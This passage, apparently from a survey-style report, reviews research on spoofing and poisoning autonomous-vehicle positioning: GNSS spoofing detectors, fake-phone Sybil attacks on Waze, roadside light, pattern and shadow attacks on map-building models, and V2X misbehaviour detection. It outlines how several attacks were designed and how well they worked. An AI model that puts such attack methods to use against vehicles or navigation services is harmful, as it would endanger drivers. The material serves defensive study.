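The detector needs the running total to catch gradual attacks. Without it, the detector found only half of the attacks in the first dataset, and the average delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds.

The data come from Abrar, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *GPS-IDS*. They drove a one-tenth-scale rover at two sites in Tucson, Arizona, and transmitted false signals to it by radio at very short range. This is more realistic than editing coordinates, but a small rover moves differently from a car on a road. They also describe signals for a chosen false location, not a carefully controlled drift, so it's unclear how subtle the attacks were.

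Sabir and colleagues trained the detector on part of the first dataset and tested it on the rest. They then applied it to the other two datasets without changes.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9932 | 0.9899 | 0.9233 |
| Normal readings flagged | 0.27% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Attacks detected | All | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Average delay | 3.5 s | 19 s | 35 s |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen spoofed reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It doesn't depend on where the designer sets the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes an earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.9999 on the second dataset,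 which came from a different location with some tree cover. The detector missed fewer than 0.1% of the spoofed readings there, but it flagged 12.6% of the normal ones, compared with 0.86% on the first dataset. The scores still separated the two groups, but the threshold no longer suited the location.

On the third dataset, a simpler check based on a Kalman filter did better than the newer liquid detector, finding both attacks after 25.5 seconds on average with no false alarms. Two attacks are too few to rank the methods, but these results don't support choosing the more complex one. A delay of 35 seconds could be too long on the road, since a successful FusionRipper attack took about half a minute on average.

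### Adding the camera view

A camera provides evidence that doesn't depend on the wheels or the heading sensor. The vision-language detector tested in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, uses a model that processes images and text together. The model receives 12 camera frames covering four seconds and a sentence that gives the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate, then classifies the manoeuvre as driving straight, turning left, turning right or stopping. A separate program uses the GNSS positions and a road map to work out whether the car has turned or moved. If the two results disagree, the system reports spoofing.

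The researchers trained the model on recordings from Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left, and tested it on their own drives in Tuscaloosa, where traffic drives on the right. The model classified 95% of the manoeuvres correctly. Without the images, its accuracy was still 82% to 86%, so speed and turning rate supplied much of the information.

All the attacks were synthetic. The researchers edited the recorded coordinates and left the camera and motion data unchanged:

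- They mirrored ten turns, so that a left turn appeared as a right turn or the reverse. The detector caught all ten.
- They made a stationary car appear to move in 20 four-second clips. It caught all 20.
- They froze the position of a moving car in 60 clips. Two versions of the detector caught 53 and 56.

Ten successes out of ten are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty, because a detector that catches only 74% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. These attacks are also fairly easy to detect without a camera, since a turning-rate sensor can tell left from right and wheel speed reveals a frozen position. In most of the missed clips, the model wrongly described the moving car as stopped, so comparing speeds directly might have worked better. The study did not cover slow drift, which is harder to detect.

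The model is too large to run continuously on most vehicles. It needs 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory and takes about half a second per clip on a server graphics processor. The system therefore runs it only when speed or turning rate changes noticeably, or when GNSS and wheel speed disagree about whether the car is moving. These conditions occurred in 14% of the clips, so running the model only then cut the average time per clip to about 70 milliseconds. A slow drift on a straight road might not trigger the model at all, so the researchers suggest also running it at regular intervals.

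| Detector | Test vehicle | Source of false positions | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive clustering | Car | Edited recordings | 0–1.4% |
| Liquid network | Small rover | Real radio signals | 0.27–12.7% |
| Vision-language model | Car | Edited recordings | Not reported |

### How many false alarms a vehicle would produce

A detector that checks once a second during an eight-hour day makes 28,800 checks. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would produce

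*28,800 × 0.0001 = 2.88*

or about three false alarms per vehicle per day. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have about 2,880. If one vehicle in that fleet came under attack each day and the detector always noticed, only about one alarm in 2,900 would be real.

At the same pace, the liquid detector's rates on the three datasets would amount to about 78, 377 and 3,600 flagged readings per vehicle per day. There would be fewer separate alarms, because false readings tend to come in groups; on the third dataset, 29 of them formed only two episodes.

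A designer can require several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. If 1% of readings are false positives and they occur independently, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, or about one false alarm a month. But a heading error or a stretch of tree cover can last for many seconds, so the improvement is smaller in practice. The liquid detector's figures already include its rule of eight successive readings.

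Raising the threshold also reduces false positives, but it slows the response. When Sabir and colleagues raised it from 60% to 90%, the false positives in the first dataset's test disappeared, but the average delay rose from 3.5 to 15.5 seconds. This result doesn't establish that the false positive rate is low enough, because the test used only some of the dataset's 46,287 normal readings. If a detector made no mistakes in *n* independent readings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even for the full dataset, that would allow nearly two false alarms a day. A developer would need millions of normal readings, from many locations, to confirm a rate of no more than one a month.

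### What a vehicle should do after an alarm

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. The receiver manufacturer u-blox suggests that an automated system could enter a safe state if it can't authenticate its data. For a lawnmower, that may mean stopping, but stopping a car unnecessarily on a highway is dangerous, and three such stops a day would be unacceptable. An attacker could also cause these stops with a crude false signal, even if the signal doesn't fool the car's navigation.

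A milder first response is to stop using GNSS and continue with the other sensors. If the car did this for one minute after each alarm, three false alarms a day would leave it without satellite positions for three minutes. Baidu's tests suggest that this would barely affect its accuracy on regular roads. The car could slow down if its lidar or cameras also became unreliable, and look for a safe place to stop only if it could no longer locate itself well enough to drive.

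Ignoring new GNSS readings doesn't remove errors that earlier ones caused. A vehicle could store recent sensor data, return to its position estimate from before the suspected attack, and recalculate its path without GNSS. Motion sensors alone could drift by several metres during a 35-second detection delay, so it would also need lidar or camera matches.

Missing authentication needs a different response from failed authentication. It may be missing only because the receiver has not yet received a complete message, for example because of buildings or jamming. Rejecting every position without a current check would often leave the device without a position, but accepting them all would let an attacker avoid the check by disrupting reception. A delivery drone could use unchecked positions for its rough route but require a second source of position before it lands.

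The vehicle also has to decide when to trust GNSS again. Detectors that compare the movement shown by GNSS with the car's measured movement can detect a false position while its error is changing, but not once the error is constant. If an attacker shifts the position by 50 metres and then holds that offset, the false position moves exactly as the car does, and the two movements match again. The alarm should therefore stay on until an independent estimate of the car's location, such as one from matching lidar to a map, agrees with the satellite position.

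## False traffic reports and attacks on maps built from sensors

A phone's owner can report a false position even if authentication proves that the satellite signal is genuine. Navigation services calculate traffic speeds from phones' position reports, and some companies build lane maps from what their customers' cars detect. An attacker can therefore corrupt a map without editing its files, by sending false reports or by changing what the cars' cameras record.

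### How phones produce a traffic map

A navigation app regularly sends the phone's position to the service, which calculates the phone's speed from two positions and the time between them. The service combines the speeds of all the phones on a stretch of road, marks the road as congested if the combined speed is too low, and updates its travel times. Users of the navigation app Waze can also report accidents, closures and hazards by hand.

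The service receives only numbers, so software that imitates many phones can report a line of cars that doesn't exist. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many separate participants. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues tried it on Waze in 2014 with 15 simulated drivers on a university campus in Israel (*Exploiting Social Navigation*). Slow cars had no effect at first, apparently because traffic on the campus was always slow. Waze showed a jam only when the simulated cars slowed down after driving faster for a while, which suggests that it compared current speeds with earlier ones. Waze recommended a different route because of the false jam, which lasted about 20 minutes after the simulated cars stopped driving.

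### Invented congestion on Waze

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested the weakness on a larger scale. A single simulated phone could place a false accident, closure or police report at any of more than 50 locations. Each report stayed on the map for about half an hour, unless two users in a row marked it as wrong. These false events also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but false traffic jams did not.

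On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to create a jam. On a busier road, the attacker has to outweigh the real drivers. To find out how Waze combined conflicting speeds, the researchers sent a fast group and a slow group of simulated cars down the same road. The results fitted this formula:

*displayed speed = (M × speed of larger group + m × average speed of all cars) / (M + m)*

Here *M* is the number of cars in the larger group and *m* the number in the smaller one. If three real cars drive at 60 mph and one simulated car at 10 mph, the ordinary average is 47.5 mph but the formula gives 57 mph, so the rule reduces the effect of a single false report. With four simulated cars and the same three real ones, the ordinary average is 31 mph and the formula gives 19 mph. The rule now helps the attacker because it gives extra weight to the larger group.

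An attacker could realistically create such a majority with simulated phones, since the researchers ran 1,000 of them on one server. They also kept a false jam on the map of a remote Texas highway for the rest of an hour-long test. Waze rerouted drivers if it expected a detour to be faster than the congested road, so an attacker could influence a route by choosing where to put the jam.

The tests used the live service, so the researchers took precautions to protect real drivers, and their university's ethics board reviewed the plan. They chose remote roads, worked mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., and continuously checked for other Waze users within miles of the test. They stopped two tests when real users came near. Because of these precautions, the "real" drivers whom the false cars outvoted were simulated too, so the tests don't show how many false cars an attacker would need on a city street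 at rush hour.

### Records of physical encounters

A service can't easily check where a phone is, but it can check whether two phones have met. Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on such meetings:

1. When two phones appear to be close together, the server tells one of them to broadcast a random name over Wi-Fi.
2. The other phone reports the name it receives. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer shows that the phones are near each other.
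3. The server records the encounter as a link between the two accounts. Repeated encounters strengthen the link.
4. A program starts from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known businesses, and follows links at random for a few steps. Accounts that it seldom reaches, relative to their number of links, get a low trust score.

Simulated phones have no radio. They can claim to have met each other, but they are linked to everyone else only through real phones that the attacker carries around. The random paths therefore rarely reach them.

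The Wi-Fi check worked in a driving test at about 65 mph. The second phone received the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The researchers tested the rest of the defence only in simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones. When all the false accounts depended on one real phone, the scores separated them from real accounts almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.98). The attacker needed at least 500 real phones, one for every two false accounts, to make the ranking no better than chance. To keep 3,000 false accounts reasonably well hidden (an AUROC below 0.75), the attacker needed 60,000 encounters with real users, spread over 500 phones.

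These results rely on artificial encounters between users because the researchers had no suitable records of real drivers' movements. The service must also choose a cutoff in the ranking below which it treats accounts as false. In one calculation, the researchers set it at the lowest 10%, or 1,100 of the 11,000 accounts. Only 1,000 accounts were false, so even a perfect ranking would have flagged 100 real users. New users are the most likely to be wrongly flagged because they have met few others. The researchers later suggested giving such accounts less weight in the traffic estimate until they have recorded some encounters, which is much milder than blocking them.

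The defence mainly limits the size of an attack. It was less accurate with 20 false accounts (0.90) than with 100 (0.99), and one slow car is enough for an attack on an empty road.

### What Waze changed

An attacker could use the same simulated phones to follow individual drivers, because the app displayed nearby users. *Ghost Riders*, the study's 2018 journal version by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes changes to the app, most of which deal with this privacy problem. By October 2015 the app sent positions only while the user was driving, and it hid where trips began and ended. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze disabled the social features in old versions and encoded the app's messages. The researchers decoded the messages within a day and found that their attack still worked.

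Waze then added a text message check before it showed identifying information to nearby users, and stopped sending out an identifier that had let others recognise drivers from one trip to the next. The researchers got past the text message check with a temporary phone number. They also recommended the encounter records to Waze but don't report that the company adopted them. These changes are all at least eight years old, so they are a poor guide to how the app works today.

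### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

On February 1, 2020, Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps changed the empty street from green to red. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce a wider range of attacks. For example, an attacker could spoof the satellite positions of everyone at a concert, making a false jam appear in another city without the phones' owners knowing. An attacker could also make a congested road look clear, sending more drivers onto it.

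They propose six countermeasures but test none of them. The table compares how well each would probably work against simulated phones and against the handcart. The last column is inferred from how the checks work.

| Proposed check | Simulated phones | Handcart of real phones |
|---|---|---|
| The phone detects false satellite signals | No effect, because the attacker controls the software | No effect, because the positions are true |
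| The service compares positions with motion sensors and mobile masts | The attacker has to falsify more data | The data are genuine |
| The service looks for sudden jams and mass movements | Could reveal a group that appears at once | Could reveal phones that move as a block |
| Manufacturers confirm each phone's identity | Blocks them | Accepts them |
| Each account earns a trust score | Accounts can vouch for each other | Accounts can vouch for each other |
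| City sensors count the traffic | Reveals that there are no cars | Reveals that there are no cars |

Encounter records would not reliably stop the handcart attack either, since its phones could record encounters with other people's phones on the street. Of the six proposals, only traffic sensors measure the information the service needs, the number of cars on the road and their speed, but they are expensive and many roads have none.

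### Why mapping models straighten forks

An attacker can also corrupt a map by altering the scene in front of the cameras. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that models that build maps from a car's own sensors tend to predict roads with matching sides. At a fork, where one edge turns off and the other continues straight, a model may draw two straight edges and leave out the turn.

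In a test on 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric scenes without any interference, VectorMapNet drew 60 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric and made the opposite mistake in only 7. MapTR made these mistakes in 31 and 19 scenes, respectively, so its bias toward symmetry is much weaker.

The researchers give three reasons for the bias. First, only about a quarter of the scenes in the training data are asymmetric. Second, these models predict each line partly from nearby lines, so a clearly visible straight edge can influence the predicted shape of the opposite edge. Third, the models draw each edge as a chain of points that can take almost any shape, which makes it easy to turn a curve into a straight line.

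The first cause works like a prior. If a quarter of roads are asymmetric, the odds are 3 to 1 against a fork before the model receives an image. If a clear view of the turn is 30 times as likely when there is a fork, seeing it changes the odds to 10 to 1 in favour. If something hides the turn and the remaining evidence favours a fork by only 1.5 to 1, the odds are still 2 to 1 against. The figures for the evidence are invented, and the models don't do this calculation explicitly. An attacker may therefore only need to hide the part of the scene that contradicts the prior, rather than make a convincing false road.

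A warning based on the model's uncertainty would probably miss these errors. MapTR's uncertainty was lower when it wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric (0.178) than when it predicted an asymmetric road (0.464).

### A light or a printed pattern at the roadside

Lou and colleagues built a two-stage attack that exploits this bias. A program first searches a map for places where one road edge curves much more than the other, and a vision-language model removes false matches. The program then simulates interference from different roadside positions and picks the one that changes the predicted map most. The interference is either a bright light that blinds part of the camera image or a board with a printed pattern. To plan the light, the attacker only needs to run the mapping model on test images, but designing the pattern requires full access to the model's internals.

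The attack has two possible aims. Road straightening removes a turn from the predicted map, so the car can't plan a route through that turn. An early turn shifts the predicted road edge outwards, so the car may plan a path across the real edge. The researchers tested both on 100 asymmetric scenes from the nuScenes dataset, using MapTR and a standard route planner. They also compared the results from the chosen positions with the best result from a random search that ran the model equally often.

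| Effect on planning | No attack | Random search | Chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable goals, light | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| Unreachable goals, pattern | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Unsafe paths, light | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Unsafe paths, pattern | 10% | 11% | 21% |

A scene has an unreachable goal if the planner finds no path to at least one destination. A path is unsafe if it crosses a real road edge. With the light, random search produced 12 of the 17 percentage points added to the rate of unsafe paths, so much of that danger comes simply from blinding the camera. Knowing the bias matters more for the printed pattern.

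The usual accuracy score, mAP, barely reflects this damage. When the early-turn attack used the light, mAP fell only from 47.1 to 44.4, but the share of scenes with unsafe paths nearly tripled. Most of the mapped lines were still about right, but the few wrong ones were where the car had to turn.

Adding lidar reduced the effect of the attack but did not eliminate it. For GeMap, a newer model, the light raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 26% with cameras alone and from 10% to 18% with cameras and lidar. The light did not affect the lidar, but the model still relied partly on its cameras to recognise road edges.

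### Tests on a real vehicle

For the physical tests, Lou and colleagues drove a car with six cameras through eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads in an industrial park. They recorded images with and without the interference and then ran MapTR on them.

| Error in the predicted map | No attack | Light | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn missing | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Turn too early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

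The light also removed turns from the map in cloudy weather and at night, while the printed pattern stopped working in the dark. In one test, a passing vehicle that briefly hid the turn caused the same error without any attack. The weakness is therefore also an ordinary safety problem, since parked lorries and passing buses hide turns every day.

These tests show that roadside interference can change a predicted map, but not that it would make a moving car crash. They covered only one selected moment per scene, and the effect weakens once the car passes the light or board. A car that combined its predictions over several seconds might still detect the turn, though perhaps too late to take it smoothly.

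As a defence, they tested more training on 2,471 asymmetric scenes. Without an attack, this raised MapTR's mAP from 47.1 to 52.5. Under attack, unreachable goals fell from 44% to 33% with the light, but only to 41% with the pattern. Unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with the light and rose from 17% to 18% with the pattern. (The starting figures for unsafe paths differ slightly from those in the main test.) The extra training is useful for ordinary driving, but it's a weak defence against somebody who can design a pattern for the model.

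### TwinIR and the second boundary

The single light often failed because a side road has two curved edges, and when the light hid one, the model could still reconstruct the turn from the other. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, August 2026), which shares some authors with the 2025 study, calls this cross-boundary compensation.

TwinIR disturbs the road edge that the attacker wants to change. It also disturbs a second edge that would help the model recover the first, if this strengthens the effect. It leaves a third edge visible because that edge supports the false layout. To remove a turn, for example, it disturbs both curved edges of the side road and leaves the straight edge across the main road visible. The sources emit near-infrared light, which people barely notice but some cameras record.

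The tests used the same 100 scenes and three mapping models. Each cell of the table lists the results for no attack, the earlier single light and TwinIR, in that order.

| Model | Unreachable goals | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26%, 40%, 51% | 13%, 26%, 32% |
| MapTR | 27%, 44%, 55% | 10%, 27%, 30% |
| DAMap | 26%, 41%, 53% | 14%, 25%, 33% |

Compared with no attack, the TwinIR attack lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 8.2 to 9.0 points when it removed turns and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when it moved them. The rate of unreachable goals rose by 25 to 28 points, and the rate of unsafe paths rose by 19 or 20 points.

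The results fit the explanation that a second edge helps the model recover, but two lights also hide more of the scene than one. Hu and colleagues don't report a comparison with the second light at an unrelated spot, which would separate the two effects. In their tests, going from two lights to five lowered mAP by only another 0.6 to 0.7 points, which suggests that the first two cover most of the useful evidence.

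There is less physical evidence than in the earlier study. The team gives examples of a straightened road and an early turn on a closed test field, but no success rate. The vehicle was stationary, and its cameras lacked the infrared filters found in many colour cameras, which would block much of the light. The team tested no defences, so the study doesn't show how much protection a filter would give.

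### Plausible shadows and wet roads

Lights and printed boards add something foreign to the scene, which a defence might remove. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for changes that would seem normal on a road. Their system, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on driving scenes to search for shadows, wet patches and surface textures that mislead MapTR without changing the road layout.

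The altered images suppressed 57.7% of the road edges that the model had detected. MIRAGE could also make the model detect an average of 1.88 nonexistent edges per scene, and the planner then stopped unnecessarily in 33% of cases.

The researchers tried three methods of cleaning the images: compression, a filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and a second image generator that redraws the picture. These methods recovered 54% to 81% of the edges suppressed by an attack that adds faint noise to the pixels, but only 19% to 36% of those suppressed by MIRAGE, because a shadow looks like a normal part of the picture.

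In a small test on a closed road, the team drew the main outlines of some patterns in chalk, and the map changed in the predicted direction. They also found similar failures in unaltered driving data, so a company can use such a search to find ordinary shadows that its own cars misread and add them to the training data.

### From one car's error to the fleet's map

Maps that a fleet builds together are exposed to both kinds of attack. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary cars detect lanes and signs as they drive, a server combines their data, and the updated map goes back to the cars. This costs much less than sending out survey vehicles and keeps the map more current, but the data are less reliable.

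Lou and colleagues argue that a car deceived at the roadside could upload its false map and mislead every vehicle that downloads the combined map. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a more direct attack, in which fake drivers or altered messages corrupt the updates to an HD map. Neither work tested an attack on a combined map. In the closest demonstration, false Waze reports appeared on Google Maps, but they described temporary events rather than lanes.

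Whether an error spreads depends on how the server combines the data. As an invented example, suppose the server changes the map only after five cars report the same difference. If each car misses a certain turn 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that five cars in a row miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a roadside board makes each car miss the turn 80% of the time, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Voting filters out random mistakes well, but it works badly against a false scene that every car passes because the five reports then share one cause.

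Several things make such an attack harder than the calculation suggests. A light that the attacker switches on for one target affects only that car and any others nearby. Cars approaching from the other direction have a different view, and each car gets a better view of the turn as it passes. Different models also make different mistakes. When Lou and colleagues used positions chosen for MapTR against VectorMapNet, unreachable goals rose by up to 15 points but unsafe paths did not increase.

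A false map entry could also reinforce itself. Nuro's tests showed that a model trained with reliable maps can copy the stored map instead of checking it. If such a model received the false map and uploaded its prediction, the server would count that prediction as new confirmation, even long after the attacker had removed the board. To prevent this, cars could send the server a second prediction made without the stored map. This takes extra computation, but only where a car is gathering evidence for an update.

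A server could also require reports from different days, directions and types of sensor before it removes a turn or moves a road edge. None of the studies tested such rules on a combined map. The rules would also delay genuine corrections, and after roadworks begin, keeping the old map may be more dangerous than accepting an unconfirmed change. A service could quickly publish a reported closure as a warning and wait for stronger evidence before redrawing the lanes, but a false warning could still lead drivers to avoid the road.

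## Position messages from nearby vehicles, and false ones

Radio messages between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment, are called V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything. A car that learns from such a message about another vehicle behind a building has only a few seconds to react, while a server that builds a shared map can wait for several reports before it changes a road on it.

### What a vehicle broadcasts

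The main V2X message is the basic safety message, which each equipped vehicle broadcasts ten times a second. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, lists its contents as position, speed, heading and brake status. European vehicles broadcast a similar message at most ten times a second.

A receiver can use these values to warn of a vehicle that its own sensors can't detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cars approach a crossroads with a building between them. The receiving car is 45 metres from the crossing point and travels at 15 metres per second. According to the message, the other car is 36 metres from the same point and travels at 12 metres per second. The receiver divides distance by speed, finds that both cars would reach the crossing point in three seconds, and warns its driver. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres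 per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop, so the car can stop about 4 metres before the crossing point.

If the message placed the other car 24 metres farther back, the receiver would calculate an arrival time of five seconds and might give no warning. A false position can therefore hide a real danger as well as cause a false alarm.

A driver who receives a false warning still decides how to respond, but future systems may act on messages automatically. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association for connected cars, describes plans to include V2X in crash-test ratings. China's 2027 programme may include warnings, while Europe's 2029 roadmap may include functions that intervene in the driving.

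### Certificates and pseudonyms

In North America, an official credential system gives each enrolled vehicle a set of digital certificates. The vehicle signs every message, and receivers check the signature before using the contents. This lets them reject messages from radios without a valid certificate, and timestamps help them reject recordings of old messages.

If a car used one permanent certificate, anybody with enough receivers could follow it around a city. Vehicles therefore switch between short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that don't reveal a lasting identity. The issuing authority can link them to a vehicle, but other drivers can't.

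Attackers can exploit this privacy measure. A car that holds several valid pseudonyms can use them at the same time and appear as several cars. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, add that an attacker could steal pseudonyms or radio units from other vehicles.

An enrolled sender can sign a false position, so some designs also give each sender a trust score based on its past messages. Shahariar and Phillips (2025) call this a second line of defence in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, but note that a sender with a good record can still lie.

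Ships and aircraft have no comparable protection. Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed over ADS-B. Messages in ADS-B and in AIS, the ship system, are unsigned, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can fake a ship or an aircraft. Air traffic controllers can compare an ADS-B position with radar, or with the times at which several ground stations received the signal. A ship's crew can compare an AIS position with radar. Far from shore or outside radar coverage, there may be no second source to check against.

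### Ways to falsify a position

Researchers usually test a few standard falsifications:

- The vehicle keeps reporting one constant position while it drives.
- It adds a fixed offset to its true position, so that it appears, for example, one lane to the left.
- It reports a new random position in every message.
- It sends correct values too late. At 15 metres per second, a delay of two seconds puts the reported position 30 metres behind the car.
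- It records another vehicle's messages and replays their contents later under one of its own pseudonyms.
- It invents many vehicles with a single radio, which is a Sybil attack like the simulated phones on Waze.

*Sybil-TraceGuard* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides Sybil attacks into four types. In the first, the attacker broadcasts a neat grid of invented cars that looks like a traffic jam. In the second, the attacker floods the channel with random positions under constantly changing pseudonyms. The other two copy real traffic: the attacker either repeats neighbours' messages immediately under new names or replays older tracks.

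A vehicle can also sign and broadcast a false position without detecting the error if someone spoofs its GNSS receiver. Revoking the vehicle's certificates would penalize the victim and would not stop the spoofer.

### Four kinds of check

Misbehaviour detection means looking for false content in messages with valid signatures. The simplest checks use physical limits. A receiver with a range of a few hundred metres can't have heard directly from a car five kilometres away, and a car that moves 50 metres in a tenth of a second would be travelling at 1,800 km/h. These checks catch most false positions chosen at random, but not one that is only a lane away from the car's true position.

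The receiver can also compare the message with its own camera, radar and lidar data. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three results: the sensors confirm the message, contradict it, or can't observe the reported position. The last result is a serious limitation because V2X is most useful for vehicles that the sensors can't detect.

Other checks compare successive messages from one sender. Xu and colleagues calculate where a car should be from its previous position and speed, then measure the distance to its new reported position. They also compare the reported speed with the distance covered, and the heading with the direction of travel. A car that claims to drive at 15 metres per second should move 1.5 metres between messages, so it fails at once if it keeps reporting the same position. A car that shifts every reported position by the same fixed offset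 passes all three comparisons, because the false track has the same shape as the true one.

Radio measurements can reveal that several identities share a transmitter. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a car 200 metres away should be 16 times weaker than the signal from one 50 metres away. If messages claiming these two positions arrive equally strong and fade together, they may come from the same radio. However, lorries and buildings also weaken signals, and an attacker can change the transmission power from one message to the next.

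### Learned detectors and missing data

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained a detector on VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated safety messages with labels for the false ones. The detector uses a short series of messages and its own earlier decisions to classify the sender as misbehaving or not. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and the penalty for missing a false message was larger than for a false alarm.

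Real receivers lose messages and values, so the researchers also deleted some of the data. They compared the detector with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The table gives F1 scores.

| Falsification | New detector, complete data | New detector, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 98% | 58% | 88% | 59% |
| Fixed offset | 98% | 81% | 72% | 60% |
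| Random position | 97% | 86% | 78% | 60% |
| Random speed | 100% | 77% | 98% | 80% |
| Delayed messages | 82% | 78% | 55% | 41% |

When no data is missing, delayed messages are the hardest to detect, probably because every value in them was once true. The table's results are for values missing completely at random. When the gaps followed a pattern, as they might behind a building, the new detector's scores stayed between 80% and 93%.

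The high score for fixed offsets is surprising, since the false track is consistent with itself. The detector may have learned where the simulated roads are and flagged cars that appeared beside them. What it learned would not carry over to another city. Sedar and Kalalas don't list the detector's inputs, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Xu and colleagues left absolute positions out of their system to avoid this problem.

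XGBoost outperformed the new detector, reversing their earlier ranking, when an attacker exploited missing values in the data. Sedar and Kalalas filled these gaps with numbers chosen to resemble normal traffic, which required knowing only the data's averages and usual variation. When the false messages reported random speeds, the attack evaded the new detector in 58% to 78% of attempts and XGBoost in at most 35%. In one set of tests, XGBoost missed fewer than 1% of attempts.

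These success rates can't cover every false message, because a detector that missed 72% of them could not have an F1 above 44%, and the new detector still scored 83% in such a test. The rates probably count only the messages with altered gaps. Overall accuracy stayed around 90%, so a routine report would show little sign of the attack.

### Tracing invented vehicles to one car

Blocking a false identity achieves little if the attacker can switch to another pseudonym. Sybil-TraceGuard therefore tries to find the car behind the invented ones:

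1. A fast filter groups messages by their behaviour and removes most normal traffic.
2. The program links the remaining identities if they are close together or one receives the other's messages.
3. A neural network examines these links and how they change over several seconds.
4. It labels each identity as a normal vehicle, a source attacker or an invented vehicle.

Message patterns are more useful than movement for detecting attacks that copy real traffic. A copied track looks plausible, but its sender may have appeared only a moment ago or may transmit unusually often.

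Xu and colleagues tested Sybil-TraceGuard on an extended version of VeReMi. Across the four attack types, it identified 95% to 100% of source attackers and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal vehicles. An ordinary neural network identified 97% of the source attackers in the grid attack but wrongly flagged 18.5% of normal vehicles. Sybil-TraceGuard still identified 94% of source attackers on a different road and 95% at a different time of day.

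One candidate input counts how many pseudonyms belong to the same identifier, but pseudonyms exist to stop receivers from making that connection. Xu and colleagues say they used the simulator's true sender identities only to create labels, but they don't explain what other identifier a receiver would have. If real receivers have no such identifier, the system may do worse on the road than in simulation.

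### Comparing whole tracks

Invented vehicles often follow nearly the same path as the car that sends their messages, and Khan and colleagues use this similarity to detect them. Each vehicle records its GPS track between roadside units and signs it. The next unit checks that at least 90% of the points lie on the road between the two units and that the car moved steadily from one to the other, then signs the track too.

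A central computer later compares every pair of tracks by their Fréchet distance. If a person walked along one track and a dog along the other, neither turning back, this distance would be the length of the shortest leash that let both finish. The computer treats any group of two or more very similar tracks as an attacker and the vehicles it invented.

In simulated traffic on a map of Dhaka, with 160 to 200 vehicles and 10% of them malicious, this method detected 94% to 95% of attackers and fake vehicles and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of legitimate vehicles. An older method, which makes each car solve a computational puzzle, detected 97% to 98% but wrongly flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers tuned the older method's settings for each test using labelled data, which gave it an advantage.

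With only 30 to 60 vehicles, the new method detected about 96% to 99% of invented vehicles. It was weaker in dense traffic because it sets its similarity limit to fit the tightest groups, so it misses invented vehicles with more scattered tracks. An attacker could probably scatter the tracks on purpose, since the roadside check accepts any plausible progress along the road.

Traffic in the "dense" test was also much sparser and faster than in a real traffic jam. The 200 vehicles shared a map of 875 square kilometres, about one for every four square kilometres, and drove at 80 to 90 km/h. In a queue, dozens of honest drivers follow almost the same track, which could raise the number of false accusations considerably.

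### What simulated traffic leaves out

All three detectors have this limitation in some form. A simulator gives researchers exact labels, which are hard to obtain on a real road, but its designers decide how to model satellite errors, lost messages and drivers. Near tall buildings, reflected satellite signals can shift a car's reported position by several metres, much as a deliberate offset would. Xu and colleagues use data with one message per second instead of ten, and leave tests on real V2X recordings to future work.

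The attacks are simulated too. The two VeReMi studies test detectors on the same types of falsification used in training. Their error rates are therefore useful for comparing methods on known attacks, but they don't predict how often a detector would fail against an attacker who had studied it.

### What to do with a suspicious sender

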